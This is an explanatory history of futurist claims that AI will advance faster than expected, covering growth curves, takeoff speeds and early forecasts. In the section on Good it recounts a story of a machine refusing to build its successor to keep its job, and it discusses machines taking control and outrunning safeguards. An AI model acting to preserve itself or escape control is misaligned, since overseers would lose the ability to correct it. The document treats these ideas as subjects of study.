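# The claim that machine intelligence will advance faster than people expect: its history in futurist writing

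## What the claim says and what "sudden" can mean

Accelerating change is the claim that technological progress speeds up over time. Writers on the future have made this claim for more than a century, and since the 1950s many have used it to argue that artificial intelligence (AI) will match and then exceed human ability earlier, and more abruptly, than most people expect. The statistician I. J. Good, the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil all argued for some version of this claim about AI, though they disagreed about the date and the mechanism.

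The claim is that machine intelligence will progress faster than people expect and that society will be unready for it. The first part can be true even if progress never accelerates, because people may have expected too little. It also depends on whose expectations are used, since AI researchers, professional forecasters and the general public may expect different things. The second part concerns whether laws, firms and schools are ready for the machines. Either part can be true without the other. For example, a chess program could improve faster than anyone forecast without requiring any response from governments, and a government could fail to prepare for a development even though its own advisers correctly predicted the year it would happen.

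Futurists give five reasons for the claim, in combinations that change from decade to decade. First, technology grows exponentially, by a constant factor in each equal period, so the next ten years will bring larger gains than the last ten. Second, people expect progress to continue at its recent rate, which Kurzweil called the intuitive linear view. Third, people don't notice progress until machines become capable enough to be useful. Fourth, machines that can design better machines would speed up their own improvement, in a runaway process that Good called an intelligence explosion. Fifth, institutions adapt slowly, so even a change everyone has noticed can happen faster than they can respond.

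Exponential growth and self-improvement are claims about the machines, so measurements can test them directly. Linear intuition and hidden progress are about the observers, and would explain why people forecast dates that are too late even when the data are public. Psychologists call part of this exponential growth bias, people's measured tendency to underestimate quantities that grow exponentially. Slow adaptation is relevant only to the second half of the claim.

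### The growth laws

Three equations carry most of the argument. In each of them x is the growing quantity (computer speed, say, or some score of machine ability), t is time, k is a constant and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. Exponential growth follows

dx/dt = kx

with the solution x = x₀e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting value. The doubling time, which is how long x takes to double, equals 0.69/k and never changes. Hyperbolic growth follows

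dx/dt = kx²

and behaves very differently, because the growth rate relative to size is now kx, which climbs as x climbs. The solution is x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t). It becomes infinite at a finite date, t = 1/(kx₀), and every doubling takes half as long as the one before. With x₀ = 1 and k = 0.1 per year, x doubles after 5 years, again after another 2.5, again after another 1.25, and passes every finite level before year 10. An exponential that sets out at the same initial rate has by then reached only 2.7.

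Hyperbolic growth interests futurists because it is one way to model self-improvement. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives the general form as dx/dt = kx^r, where x becomes infinite at a finite date if r is above 1. Some recent models get such an r by having AI systems do the research. A more efficient AI is then equivalent to a larger research staff, and r exceeds 1 if the extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Growth can also outpace every exponential without ever becoming infinite, a possibility that economists' models tend to obscure. Ord's example is dx/dt = x log x, whose solution is an exponential of an exponential. Superexponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking, therefore does not guarantee a singularity in the mathematical sense, which is a vertical asymptote. (Vinge used the word for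 the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes earlier models of the future useless.) Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The usual view is that the equation stops fitting before the date it gives.

The third law includes a ceiling, L:

dx/dt = kx(1 − x/L)

This is the logistic curve, the best-known of the S-shaped curves called sigmoids. When x is far below L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where x is half the ceiling L, and then slows toward zero.

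A logistic curve starts out almost identical to an exponential, then falls below it. When the logistic has reached a value x and its ceiling is L, the exponential is 1/(1 − x/L) times as high. It is about 1% higher when the logistic is at 1% of its ceiling, about 11% higher at 10%, and 100% higher at 50%. Measurement error can easily hide an 11% gap, so data that stop at 10% of the ceiling give almost no sign that the ceiling exists.

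More careful measurement would not always help. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) constructs a family of sigmoids that are purely exponential up to half the ceiling, so even an infinite number of error-free readings below that point could not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. Early data give a good estimate of the growth rate but a very poor one of the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues also found that forecasts based on such data tend to err by placing the inflection point close to the date of the forecast.

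Recent measurements of AI show the difficulty. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, plots the time horizon of successive AI systems, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR reads the plot as exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a sigmoid to the same data and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, before the paper was written. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, so this one left room for only one more doubling. METR's plot, which runs to Claude Mythos in May 2026, still shows exponential growth. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, the time horizon would about triple in the eleven months after June 2025, which is more than the sigmoid allows. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*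 (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the individual points but does not dispute the exponential growth. Ge and colleagues also offered a second model, with separate sigmoids for the underlying language model and for its trained reasoning. Its projections are much the same as those of METR's exponential until July 2026, so the plot ends too soon to test it. They granted that data alone can rule out neither view.

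Hyperbolic growth is also hard to tell from exponential growth early on. In the example above, the hyperbolic curve stands at 1.111 after one year and the exponential at 1.105. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) treats today's exponential trends as consistent with a model that becomes infinite at a finite date. A straight line would stand at 1.100 after one year, which is why linear intuition works well over short spans. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), a study of how to fit population models, notes that early exponential growth is roughly linear. But after fifty years the straight line has reached 6 and the exponential 148.

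### A goal twenty years away

Suppose a quantity doubles every year and reaches its goal in year 20. It reaches 1% of the goal in about year 13 and 3% in year 15. In year 15, a forecaster might assume that every year will add as much as the last one did, which was 1.56% of the goal. The forecaster will then predict that the remaining 96.9% will take 62 years, when it will take 5.

| Year | Share of the goal reached | Years left, by a straight line from the last year's gain | Years actually left |
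|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 2,046 | 10 |
| 13 | 0.8% | 254 | 7 |
| 15 | 3.1% | 62 | 5 |
| 17 | 12.5% | 14 | 3 |
| 19 | 50% | 2 | 1 |

This forecaster makes no mistake with the data and updates every year. The forecaster predicts year 77 in year 15 and year 31 in year 17, and the prediction is still a year late in year 19. If people were drawing straight lines through exponential growth, we would therefore expect their forecasts to keep moving earlier.

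The threshold of usefulness delays public notice even further. If the machine is useless until it reaches a tenth of the goal, the public has no reason to notice it before the second half of year 16, when more than four fifths of the time has passed.

But the example assumes its own conclusion, that the doubling continues. A reading of 3% in year 15 also fits a logistic curve that levels off at 30% of the goal, because 3% is only a tenth of that ceiling, and at that point the logistic and exponential curves are still only about 11% apart. In that case progress never reaches the goal, and the forecaster who said 62 years was too optimistic. Anyone who uses the arithmetic as an argument about AI needs an independent reason to think the ceiling is high.

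### Four senses of "sudden"

The growth in the twenty-year example has no jumps, and someone who knew the doubling time could have predicted the date of the ending. Whether that ending is sudden depends on what "sudden" means, and writers on AI have used the word in at least four senses.

In its plainest sense, "sudden" means that a change takes years where people are used to decades. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, an enormous change by the standards of most industries. This growth followed a published forecast, and the makers and buyers of computers planned around the next doubling. The change was fast, but it didn't break the trend, cause much surprise or overwhelm anyone.

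A discontinuity is a jump far above the earlier trend. The research group AI Impacts, in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), measures the size of a discontinuity in years of progress at the old rate. If a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year, a new device that reaches 800 represents 100 years of progress in 5, a discontinuity of 95 years. By this measure, the Eiffel Tower in 1889 was a discontinuity of about 10,000 years in the record height of structures. But anyone in Paris could watch it being built, no institution had to adapt quickly to it, and its record stood for four decades, so building heights were not rising quickly overall.

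The size of a discontinuity depends on the growth law assumed for the earlier trend. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the tonnage of Royal Navy battleships, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. Large jumps appear to be uncommon. AI Impacts examined 38 trends, chosen because they looked likely to contain jumps, and found only ten events that were clearly a century or more ahead of a trend. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and turned much of the field towards such networks, was less than ten years ahead of the trend in error rates, though that trend was only two years old.

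An intelligence explosion would not strictly be a discontinuity either, as AI Impacts observes in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities). Each step would be only a little faster than the last, but if the growth rate rose far enough, the explosion would look much like a discontinuity from outside. AI Impacts also considers whether smooth technical progress could produce a jump in usefulness, as gradual improvements in boats might one day bring the next island within reach. It doubts that this happens often, because if crossing the threshold is worth a great deal, builders will spend heavily to cross it early, and the high cost of the first machines that manage it will offset much of the gain. This argument is about economic value, so it does not rule out a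 jump in what the machines can physically do.

People regularly confuse discontinuity with speed, partly because AI researchers long used the phrase "slow takeoff" for progress that is smooth but not necessarily slow. Paul Christiano, the researcher most associated with the phrase, counts a takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a four-year doubling would be far faster than anything in economic history. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that smooth progress may well be faster than sudden progress, because useful AI would help build better AI throughout. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares smooth progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. In the model it discusses, by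 the researcher Tom Davidson, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

Surprise, the third sense, depends on what forecasters expected, and they can be wrong even about a trend that continues unchanged. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and others have kept predicting an imminent peak since then. Sandberg and colleagues note that production kept growing. The growth was gradual, and nobody needed new institutions to deal with it. Early forecasts of COVID-19 were also too low, but the process was much faster. One paper of July 2020 projected a total of 14.12 million infections worldwide, and about a year later the count was at least ten times that. Surprise is the sense that matters most for the first half of the claim, and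 it requires neither a discontinuity nor an explosion.

Finally, a change can be sudden relative to how quickly institutions respond to it. The Keeling Curve shows that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air has risen smoothly for decades. Scientists warned about the rise early, but governments still have not acted fast enough to stop it. Nguyen and Fithian report a proposal that METR's plot could guide AI policy as the Keeling Curve did climate policy, but the slow response to the curve makes it a somewhat discouraging precedent.

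The usual worry about AI is that speed or a jump would cause this fourth kind of suddenness. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that fast change leaves society too little time to work out a response, and that a jump could make AI systems too capable for the safeguards in place at the time. Slow diffusion, in which firms, people and institutions take a long time to adopt a technology, can give society more time to respond even when laboratories move quickly.

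Relative speed is what matters here, and the institutions may speed up too. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter asked whether anyone inside an intelligence explosion would feel it if everything accelerated together. Commenters on the LessWrong post disagree over a practical version of his question. If people can learn from AI systems and use them to supervise the next ones, a pace that would overwhelm today's institutions might be manageable a few years later. One commenter who expects a sharp takeoff rejects this, arguing that an advanced machine's thinking would be too alien for people to stay coupled to it.

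## 1904 to 1973: from Henry Adams to the intelligence explosion

### Adams and the doubling of coal power

The American historian Henry Adams made one of the earliest attempts to measure accelerating change in *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography, *The Education of Henry Adams*. He dated the chapter 1904 and had the book privately printed in 1907. It went on public sale in 1918, after his death. Adams chose coal as his physical measure of progress because nineteenth-century society already judged its progress by coal output. He estimated that the power the world got from coal had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900.

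Adams's estimate is for useful power, and coal tonnage grew more slowly. Six doublings multiply power by 64, but Adams also reckoned that a ton of coal gave three to four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840. Tonnage therefore needed to grow only 16 to 21 times, doubling every 14 or 15 years. The 1907 printing dates the doubling from 1800 instead of 1840. This fits a remark in the later text that the forces at society's command had grown a thousandfold or more since 1800, because ten doublings over the century multiply power by 1,024.

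Adams applied the rate to ocean steamers. In 1905 anyone could pay a small sum to cross the Atlantic on a 30,000-horsepower ship. Halving that power every ten years gave him 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough. He didn't compare this result with the engines of a real ship of 1835, so it was hardly a test of the rate. He also used ten years for the temperatures that industry could reach and for new forces such as radiation, though he admitted that he had no comparable ratio for them.

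Adams had no statistics for the years before about 1820. He suggested a doubling time of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century and applied the same rate back to 1400, remarking that the exact period mattered little once the reader had granted the acceleration. This weakens his argument, because his doubling time stays at ten years between 1840 and 1900, which is ordinary exponential growth. It shortens only when he includes the earlier centuries, for which he had guessed the rate.

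Adams also offered a "formula of squares", in which each century's force is the square of the previous century's. A series that starts at 2 then runs 4, 16, 256, 65,536, which is Ord's exponential of an exponential. Adams chose the formula because it was simple, and said that any other would do as well.

Adams projected this rate forward and expected an American living in the year 2000 to control unlimited power and to find the nineteenth century as childlike as the fourth. Ten more doublings would have multiplied power by about a thousand. His rule failed as a law about energy, because world energy use rose only about ten to fifteen times over the twentieth century, doubling roughly every 25 to 30 years.

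Adams's account of why people had been surprised has lasted better. He recalled that John Stuart Mill's generation had expected growth to give way to a stationary period, and that men who were elderly in the 1840s died believing this. Statisticians in his day, he wrote, still assumed that consumption would stay nearly level. This resembles Kurzweil's intuitive linear view, except that Mill's generation expected growth to stop altogether. Adams also hinted at a cause of the acceleration. Inventions sped one another up, and the number of minds working on new forces had grown from a few hundred at most in 1838 to many thousands in 1905.

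Adams knew that the growth might end. He wrote that the human mind must reach its limits of growth if it behaved like a vegetable, and that it would swing past the sun into some new equilibrium if it behaved like a comet, but he did not choose between these images. He worried about education. He thought the average mind had given up by 1850, and that Americans of 1900 had little hope of preparing those of 2000 for a world whose complexities doubled every ten years. The human mind had coped so far, and nothing proved that it would fail, "but it would need to jump". The chapter is about people and does not mention thinking machines.

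### Turing, von Neumann and the word "singularity"

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, the mathematician Alan Turing argued that once machine thinking had begun, it would not take long to outstrip human powers. He based this on the advantages machines would have rather than on growth curves. Machines would not die, so they would keep what they had learned, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He thought people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

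Turing's claim is about the interval between the first thinking machines and machines that surpass people, so it can be true even if the first thinking machine is a long way off. In a 1950 paper, he had guessed that in about fifty years a computer would be able to mislead 30% of questioners into taking it for a person during a five-minute typed conversation. Someone who accepted both views would expect thinking machines to take decades to arrive and then to surpass people quickly.

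The word "singularity" comes from *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician who helped to design the modern computer. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was making to human life. Together these seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, a function near an essential singularity does not settle towards any value, even infinity, so the phrase suits a future that nobody can extrapolate. But the remark is one sentence of reminiscence, in Ulam's words, with no date or quantity.

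Later writers have often treated the remark as an early forecast of superhuman machines. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, wrote that von Neumann seems to have had normal progress in mind, whereas Vinge himself considered superhuman intelligence essential to the idea. Von Neumann's other writing supports this reading. His 1955 essay for *Fortune*, "Can We Survive Technology?", is about nuclear power, automation and control of the weather, and attributes the danger to the Earth having become too small for its technology. He also did not think that scientific progress was bound to continue. Ulam remembered him saying that humanity might lose its curiosity about science and turn to entirely different things. Ulam thought von Neumann's forecasts of the Second World War were amazingly good, but recorded that after 1945 von Neumann wrongly considered another calamity extremely likely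 almost at once.

### Good's argument, step by step

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave a reason why progress in machine intelligence should speed itself up. He later cited a 1951 page of the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* for the idea, and he set it out in a lecture at IBM in December 1958. The printed lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), is mostly about artificial neural networks, but on the last page Good wrote that once people have built a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they can use it to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and machines would take over all the problems of science and technology.

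In the lecture, Good made an argument about warning time that he left out of his famous later paper. He thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to some critical size. If so, the world would go very quickly from having no very good machines to having many exceedingly good ones. He therefore urged researchers to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, because partial successes would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. Ordinary computers did turn out to be useful long before they were intelligent, but it is less clear that they gave people a better idea of what was coming.

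His best-known statement is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which he drafted in 1963 and published in 1965. The argument takes up one paragraph there, and its steps are these:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
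3. The ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can. Since people designed it, it can design machines better than itself.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

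By definition, an ultraintelligent machine can design machines, since one that wrote superb poetry but could not do engineering would not count as ultraintelligent. A designer far better than any person should be able to improve on a human design, so the argument supports one improvement. It does not establish that an explosion would follow, because it does not show that the improved machine can make an equally large improvement on itself, or how long that would take.

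Good did answer one objection to repeated improvement, which he took from a science fiction story. In the story, a machine refused to design its successor because it didn't want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could improve itself instead, by acquiring new equipment.

In the same paper, Good made a much less quoted argument about the gap between human-level and superhuman machines. The British scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television in August 1962 that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine with ordinary abilities would be uneconomical. But if anyone could build one, he thought it fairly probable that the same machine at double the cost would be ultraintelligent.

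If he was right, the gap would last only until the builders doubled their budget or the price of components halved. With prices halving every two years, that would take two years at most. This argument for a sudden transition does not depend on machines designing machines, because people could cross the gap by spending more.

Good did not explain in 1965 why the factor should be two. He came nearest in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a 1962 essay, where he supposed that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, but a further small percentage increase in cost would bring it to the level of the baby Newton and beyond. People could educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Biology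 gives some support to the step from an ordinary baby to Newton, since Newton's brain presumably needed little more material than anyone else's. But it offers no example of a brain that far surpasses all human brains, as the machine in Good's cost estimate would.

Someone had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", although he added that it was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a Keynes to build it, or that even this much would be easy to raise before the machine existed.

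### Does each gain bring another as large?

The explosion can happen only if each gain in the ability to design machines produces a further gain at least as large, a premise Good left unstated. To calculate the consequences, suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability, its successor scores 120, and every later gain is a fixed multiple of the one before.

| Size of each gain relative to the last | Score after 10 generations | Score after 50 generations | Eventual ceiling |
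|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| 0.9 | 230 | 299 | 300 |
| 1 | 300 | 1,100 | none |
| 1.1 | 419 | 23,378 | none |

If the multiple is below 1, the machines keep improving forever but never pass a fixed ceiling. At exactly 1, they improve without limit, but by the same amount each time. Only a multiple above 1 produces the runaway improvement that Good described.

The time it takes to design each generation matters as much as the multiple. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, equal gains add up to an infinite score within two years. If the design time doubles instead, ten generations take 1,023 years, and a multiple of 1.1 is too small to produce rapid progress. Good specified neither the multiple nor the design times. In a note to the 1962 essay, he said that by "explosive" he meant far faster than had ever occurred before in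 any science, which doesn't require unlimited growth.

The premise is also stronger than his practical conclusion requires. At a multiple of 0.9 the process levels off at three times the starting score, which could still leave human intelligence far behind if the first machine is already far beyond any person. An opponent therefore has to show that returns diminish so quickly that the process levels off close to where the machines start.

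The multiple depends on the scale. If the score is the number of hours a machine needs for a standard design problem, and each generation halves it, the savings shrink from 50 hours to 25 to 12.5, even though the number of problems solved in a week doubles each time. Intelligence has no natural unit that would settle which scale is right, so the premise has no definite meaning until somebody specifies what the machines are improving at.

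Good had considered several reasons why the gains might run out. A brain with too many neurons might have insurmountable problems of organisation, as some firms and countries do, but he thought that head size and the limits of nerve cells better explained the limit on human intelligence. He also allowed that machines might hit a ceiling, though he bet that none existed. They would then be merely "fantastically useful" for looking up information, while their music and poetry remained uninspired. In that case, he hoped that specially bred human geniuses might remove the ceiling.

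In a note at the end of the essay, the editor makes a different objection, that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them. Human scientists might also sometimes have the advantage, because they can draw on experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. The editor's example was psychical research, but the objection holds for any field in which progress depends on slow experiments. Half a century later, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started from Good's paragraph and still considered the returns on reinvested intelligence an open problem.

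Good was more willing to give dates. In the 1958 lecture he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which put it between 1972 and 1988. In 1962 he named 1978. In the 1965 paper he was more cautious, calling an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, but none had been built when the century ended. A forecaster who says "more probable than not" expects to be wrong fairly often, so one failure is weak evidence against his judgment. It is no evidence about what would follow if such a machine existed.

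He was early about ordinary hardware too. Good was sure that large computers would run at a billion pulses per second by 1980. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, ran at 80 million, and commercial processors reached a billion only in 2000. His description of the machine was better than his dates. He expected a very large artificial neural network with a strong command of language, which people would train partly by reward and punishment, and this is recognisably how laboratories build their leading systems today. (He also expected its neurons to communicate by miniature radio.)

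### The forecasts that came too soon

Good was a statistician speculating outside his main field. The people writing the first AI programs gave earlier dates than he did. On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a talk he had prepared with Allen Newell at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, announced that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that within "a visible future" these machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

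Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. They also predicted that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. According to the text of the forecasts in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a mailing-list post, they based them on recent results and "the speed with which research in this field is progressing", so they were extrapolating from the field's first few years.

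The clearest result is in chess, where a feat forecast to take ten years took forty. AGIRecord, an anonymous online tracker of AI forecasts, notes that the strongest programs of 1968 were well below master level and that no computer beat a reigning world champion in a match until IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. A program that could fairly be credited with a significant new theorem came at about the same time, in 1996, when a theorem prover settled an algebra problem open since the 1930s. The Conversable Economist (2020), in *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived*, found the size of the changes striking because the forecasters were so well informed.

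Simon later went further and wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. AGIRecord attributes the sentence to his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* and dates it to 1965, while the blog post *This week in The History of AI* attributes it to *The New Science of Management Decision*, published in 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and machines could not do all human work by either date. Simon's prediction was about technical capability. He expected people to keep jobs that needed flexible handling of rough surroundings or face-to-face contact, because they would still have a comparative advantage in that work.

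The most extreme forecast of the period may be a misquotation. In November 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. It would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and a few months later have incalculable powers. Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him. Other researchers told the same reporter that fifteen years was more realistic, so similar confidence was common even if Minsky never said it. The quotation combines an early date with a gap of months between average and superhuman ability, much as Good's forecast had.

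The people who made these forecasts knew the programs well but were still far out. Open Philanthropy (2016), an American grantmaker that reviewed old AI forecasts, suggests that some early researchers expected to discover how the human mind works within years. This may explain their error, since a programmer who believed it would think the only work left was to write the discovery down as a program. Moravec later said the delay was because the computers were not powerful enough.

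Not everyone expected machines to surpass people soon. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who later funded much early American AI research, accepted in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that machines would probably outdo the brain at most of its functions "in due course". A program on an IBM 704 was already proving geometry theorems about as fast as Brooklyn high school students, and making similar mistakes. But Licklider expected people and computers to work together first, and wrote that this period might last 10 years or 500. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, told the readers of *Fortune* that a "colossal job" remained, and pointed out that even the lowest animals live and reproduce without instruction, which no computer could do.

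The leading researchers of these years predicted machine intelligence decades too early, so their forecasts count against the claim that it arrives sooner than people expect. The magazine journalist's forecast was more accurate than those from the camp of the two future Nobel and Turing prizewinners.

### Dreyfus and Lighthill reply

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected to the extrapolation itself. In "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", written for the RAND Corporation in 1965, he observed that researchers in game playing, translation, problem solving and pattern recognition had all achieved early, dramatic success with simple cases, but that progress slowed or stopped when they turned to harder ones. The optimists measured progress by movement towards the goal. Dreyfus replied that, by that standard, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon.

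Dreyfus thought he knew why the early successes didn't carry over. People playing chess have a vague awareness of the whole board that draws their attention to the part that matters, so they don't count out all the possibilities. They can also tell the essential from the accidental and tolerate ambiguity without first removing it. Dreyfus argued that a digital computer following explicit rules could do none of this, so faster machines would not close the gap. In terms of the growth laws, he was saying that such programs had a low ceiling, and that Simon and Newell had mistaken the early part of a logistic curve for an exponential.

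Dreyfus was right about the next ten years and right that the early rate of progress was a poor guide. But chess was a weaker example for him than it seemed. In 1967 he lost to Mac Hack, a chess program written at MIT. Deep Blue later beat the world champion largely by examining some 200 million positions a second, which showed that a machine could play better than people without playing the way they do.

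In 1973 the Science Research Council, which paid for much of British academic research, published an assessment of the field that it had commissioned from Sir James Lighthill, a British applied mathematician. Lighthill quoted letters from able scientists who hoped for all-purpose intelligence on a human scale in the 1980s and machines exceeding human intelligence by 2000. He found that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised over the previous twenty-five years. He was most favourable to work on industrial automation and on models of the nervous system, and most critical of the general-purpose robots that were supposed to connect the two.

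Lighthill blamed the combinatorial explosion. A chess player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so looking six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means examining 30⁶ or 729 million sequences. Each further move multiplies the work by 30, so a computer a thousand times as fast sees only about two moves further. This complicates inferences from hardware to intelligence, because exponential growth in computing power gives only linear growth in how many moves ahead the machine can look. Good's premise could fail in the same way, since a thousandfold improvement in the machine might improve the next design very little.

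The calculation assumes that the program examines every sequence of moves. Programmers already knew how to discard lines of play that could not affect the choice of move, which in the best case lets a program look twice as far ahead for the same work. AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start, and much of their work was on ways around it. John McCarthy, who had given artificial intelligence its name, debated Lighthill on BBC television in 1973 and complained in a later review that Lighthill's report ignored the study of intelligence as a subject in its own right. Lighthill had shown that faster computers would not be enough without better methods, but this left open whether such methods were possible. British funding for AI still shrank to a handful of universities.

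### Whether society could keep up

Machine intelligence came later than predicted, but people had already begun to argue that society would be unready for it. Their evidence came from older technologies. In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn argued that tools, machines and buildings change first, and that the laws and customs regulating their use follow after a delay, which he called cultural lag.

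Ogburn's best example was industrial accidents. Machinery had made serious injuries common in American factories by about 1870, but an injured worker still had to sue under liability rules that dated from an age of small workshops. States began to pass lasting workmen's compensation laws only around 1910. Ogburn counted the intervening decades as the lag, and injured workers and their families bore the cost. He made a similar argument about forests, which Americans kept cutting as they had on the frontier long after the frontier was gone.

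Measuring a lag this way requires deciding when the law should have changed, and a factory owner in 1890 might have denied that compensation was due at all. A lag also does not require technology to accelerate, since a law can be forty years late in a slowly changing world, but acceleration makes the same delay more serious. If something doubles every ten years, as coal power did in Adams's estimate, a law that is forty years behind suits a time when that quantity was one sixteenth of its present size. With a doubling time of two years, the quantity would have been about a millionth of its present size.

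Ogburn also had a theory of acceleration. He argued that inventions are largely new combinations of existing ones, so a society with more inventions has more material for the next. He and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, as evidence that existing knowledge matters more than individual genius. He compared the growth to compound interest, though combination could in principle produce faster growth. The number of possible pairs rises with the square of the number of inventions, and if a fixed share of all pairs produced something new each year, growth would be hyperbolic. Most pairs can't be usefully combined, so hyperbolic growth is more an upper limit than a forecast.

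By the early 1960s writers were applying the idea to computers. A 1974 article, reproduced on the blog Symmetrical Data Security (2023), quotes the social scientist Donald Michael. In 1962 he expected that within twenty years most citizens would be unable to understand the "cybernated" world, the problems of government would be beyond even college graduates, and a small, almost separate society would live in rapport with the advanced computers. Adams had a similar fear for the average mind. The article also lists several prominent American radicals who called for a guaranteed minimum income in response to the coming of automation. By 1982, Michael's date, high-street shops were selling computers and the separate society had not formed, although his doubts about public understanding would be harder to refute.

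Alvin Toffler took the argument to a mass audience with *Future Shock* (1970). He defined future shock as the distress people suffer when they undergo too much change in too short a time. Ogburn had looked at laws, but Toffler was concerned with the nerves and habits of individuals, who he thought had a limited capacity to adapt.

To show the acceleration, he divided the last 50,000 years into some 800 lifetimes of about 62 years each. By his count, people had spent about 650 of them in caves, and most of the goods in daily use dated from the 800th. He also cited a study of household appliances, which found that those introduced in the United States before 1920, such as the vacuum cleaner and the refrigerator, took an average of 34 years to reach peak production, while those introduced between 1939 and 1959, such as television and the electric frying pan, took eight.

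The comparison between older and newer appliances is biased towards showing that diffusion sped up, because an appliance introduced in 1950 could not have had 34 years to peak before the 1960s study. Slow products from the later period would either have been missing from the sample or have had their peak dated too early, and both errors shorten the later group's average. Some of the fall from 34 years to eight may be real, but we cannot tell how much from these figures.

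Toffler's evidence of harm came from medicine. The psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe had scored how much a person's life had changed by adding up points for events such as divorce, bereavement, a new job or a house move. In a study of some 3,000 American sailors, those in the top tenth for recent change had one and a half to two times as much illness on their next voyage as those in the bottom tenth. This is decent evidence that upheaval in a person's own life is associated with illness. But the questionnaire asked about marriages, debts and deaths in the family, so a sailor could score very high even if technology had not changed at all.

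## 1983 to 1998: Vinge and Moravec date the change from computer hardware

Simon and Newell had extrapolated from a few years of results with their own programs. Vernor Vinge and Hans Moravec extrapolated from computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Anyone who knows how much computing a brain does and how fast computers are improving can calculate when a cheap computer will do as much. The date doesn't depend on how well current programs work, so a forecaster could keep to it through years when AI looked like a failure. But the calculation only gives a date for the hardware, and a computer that powerful might still not be intelligent.

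### Vinge's four routes and his window

In a talk to the computing association USENIX, Vinge (2005) traced his advocacy of the singularity to a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine. He gave the full argument ten years later, at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

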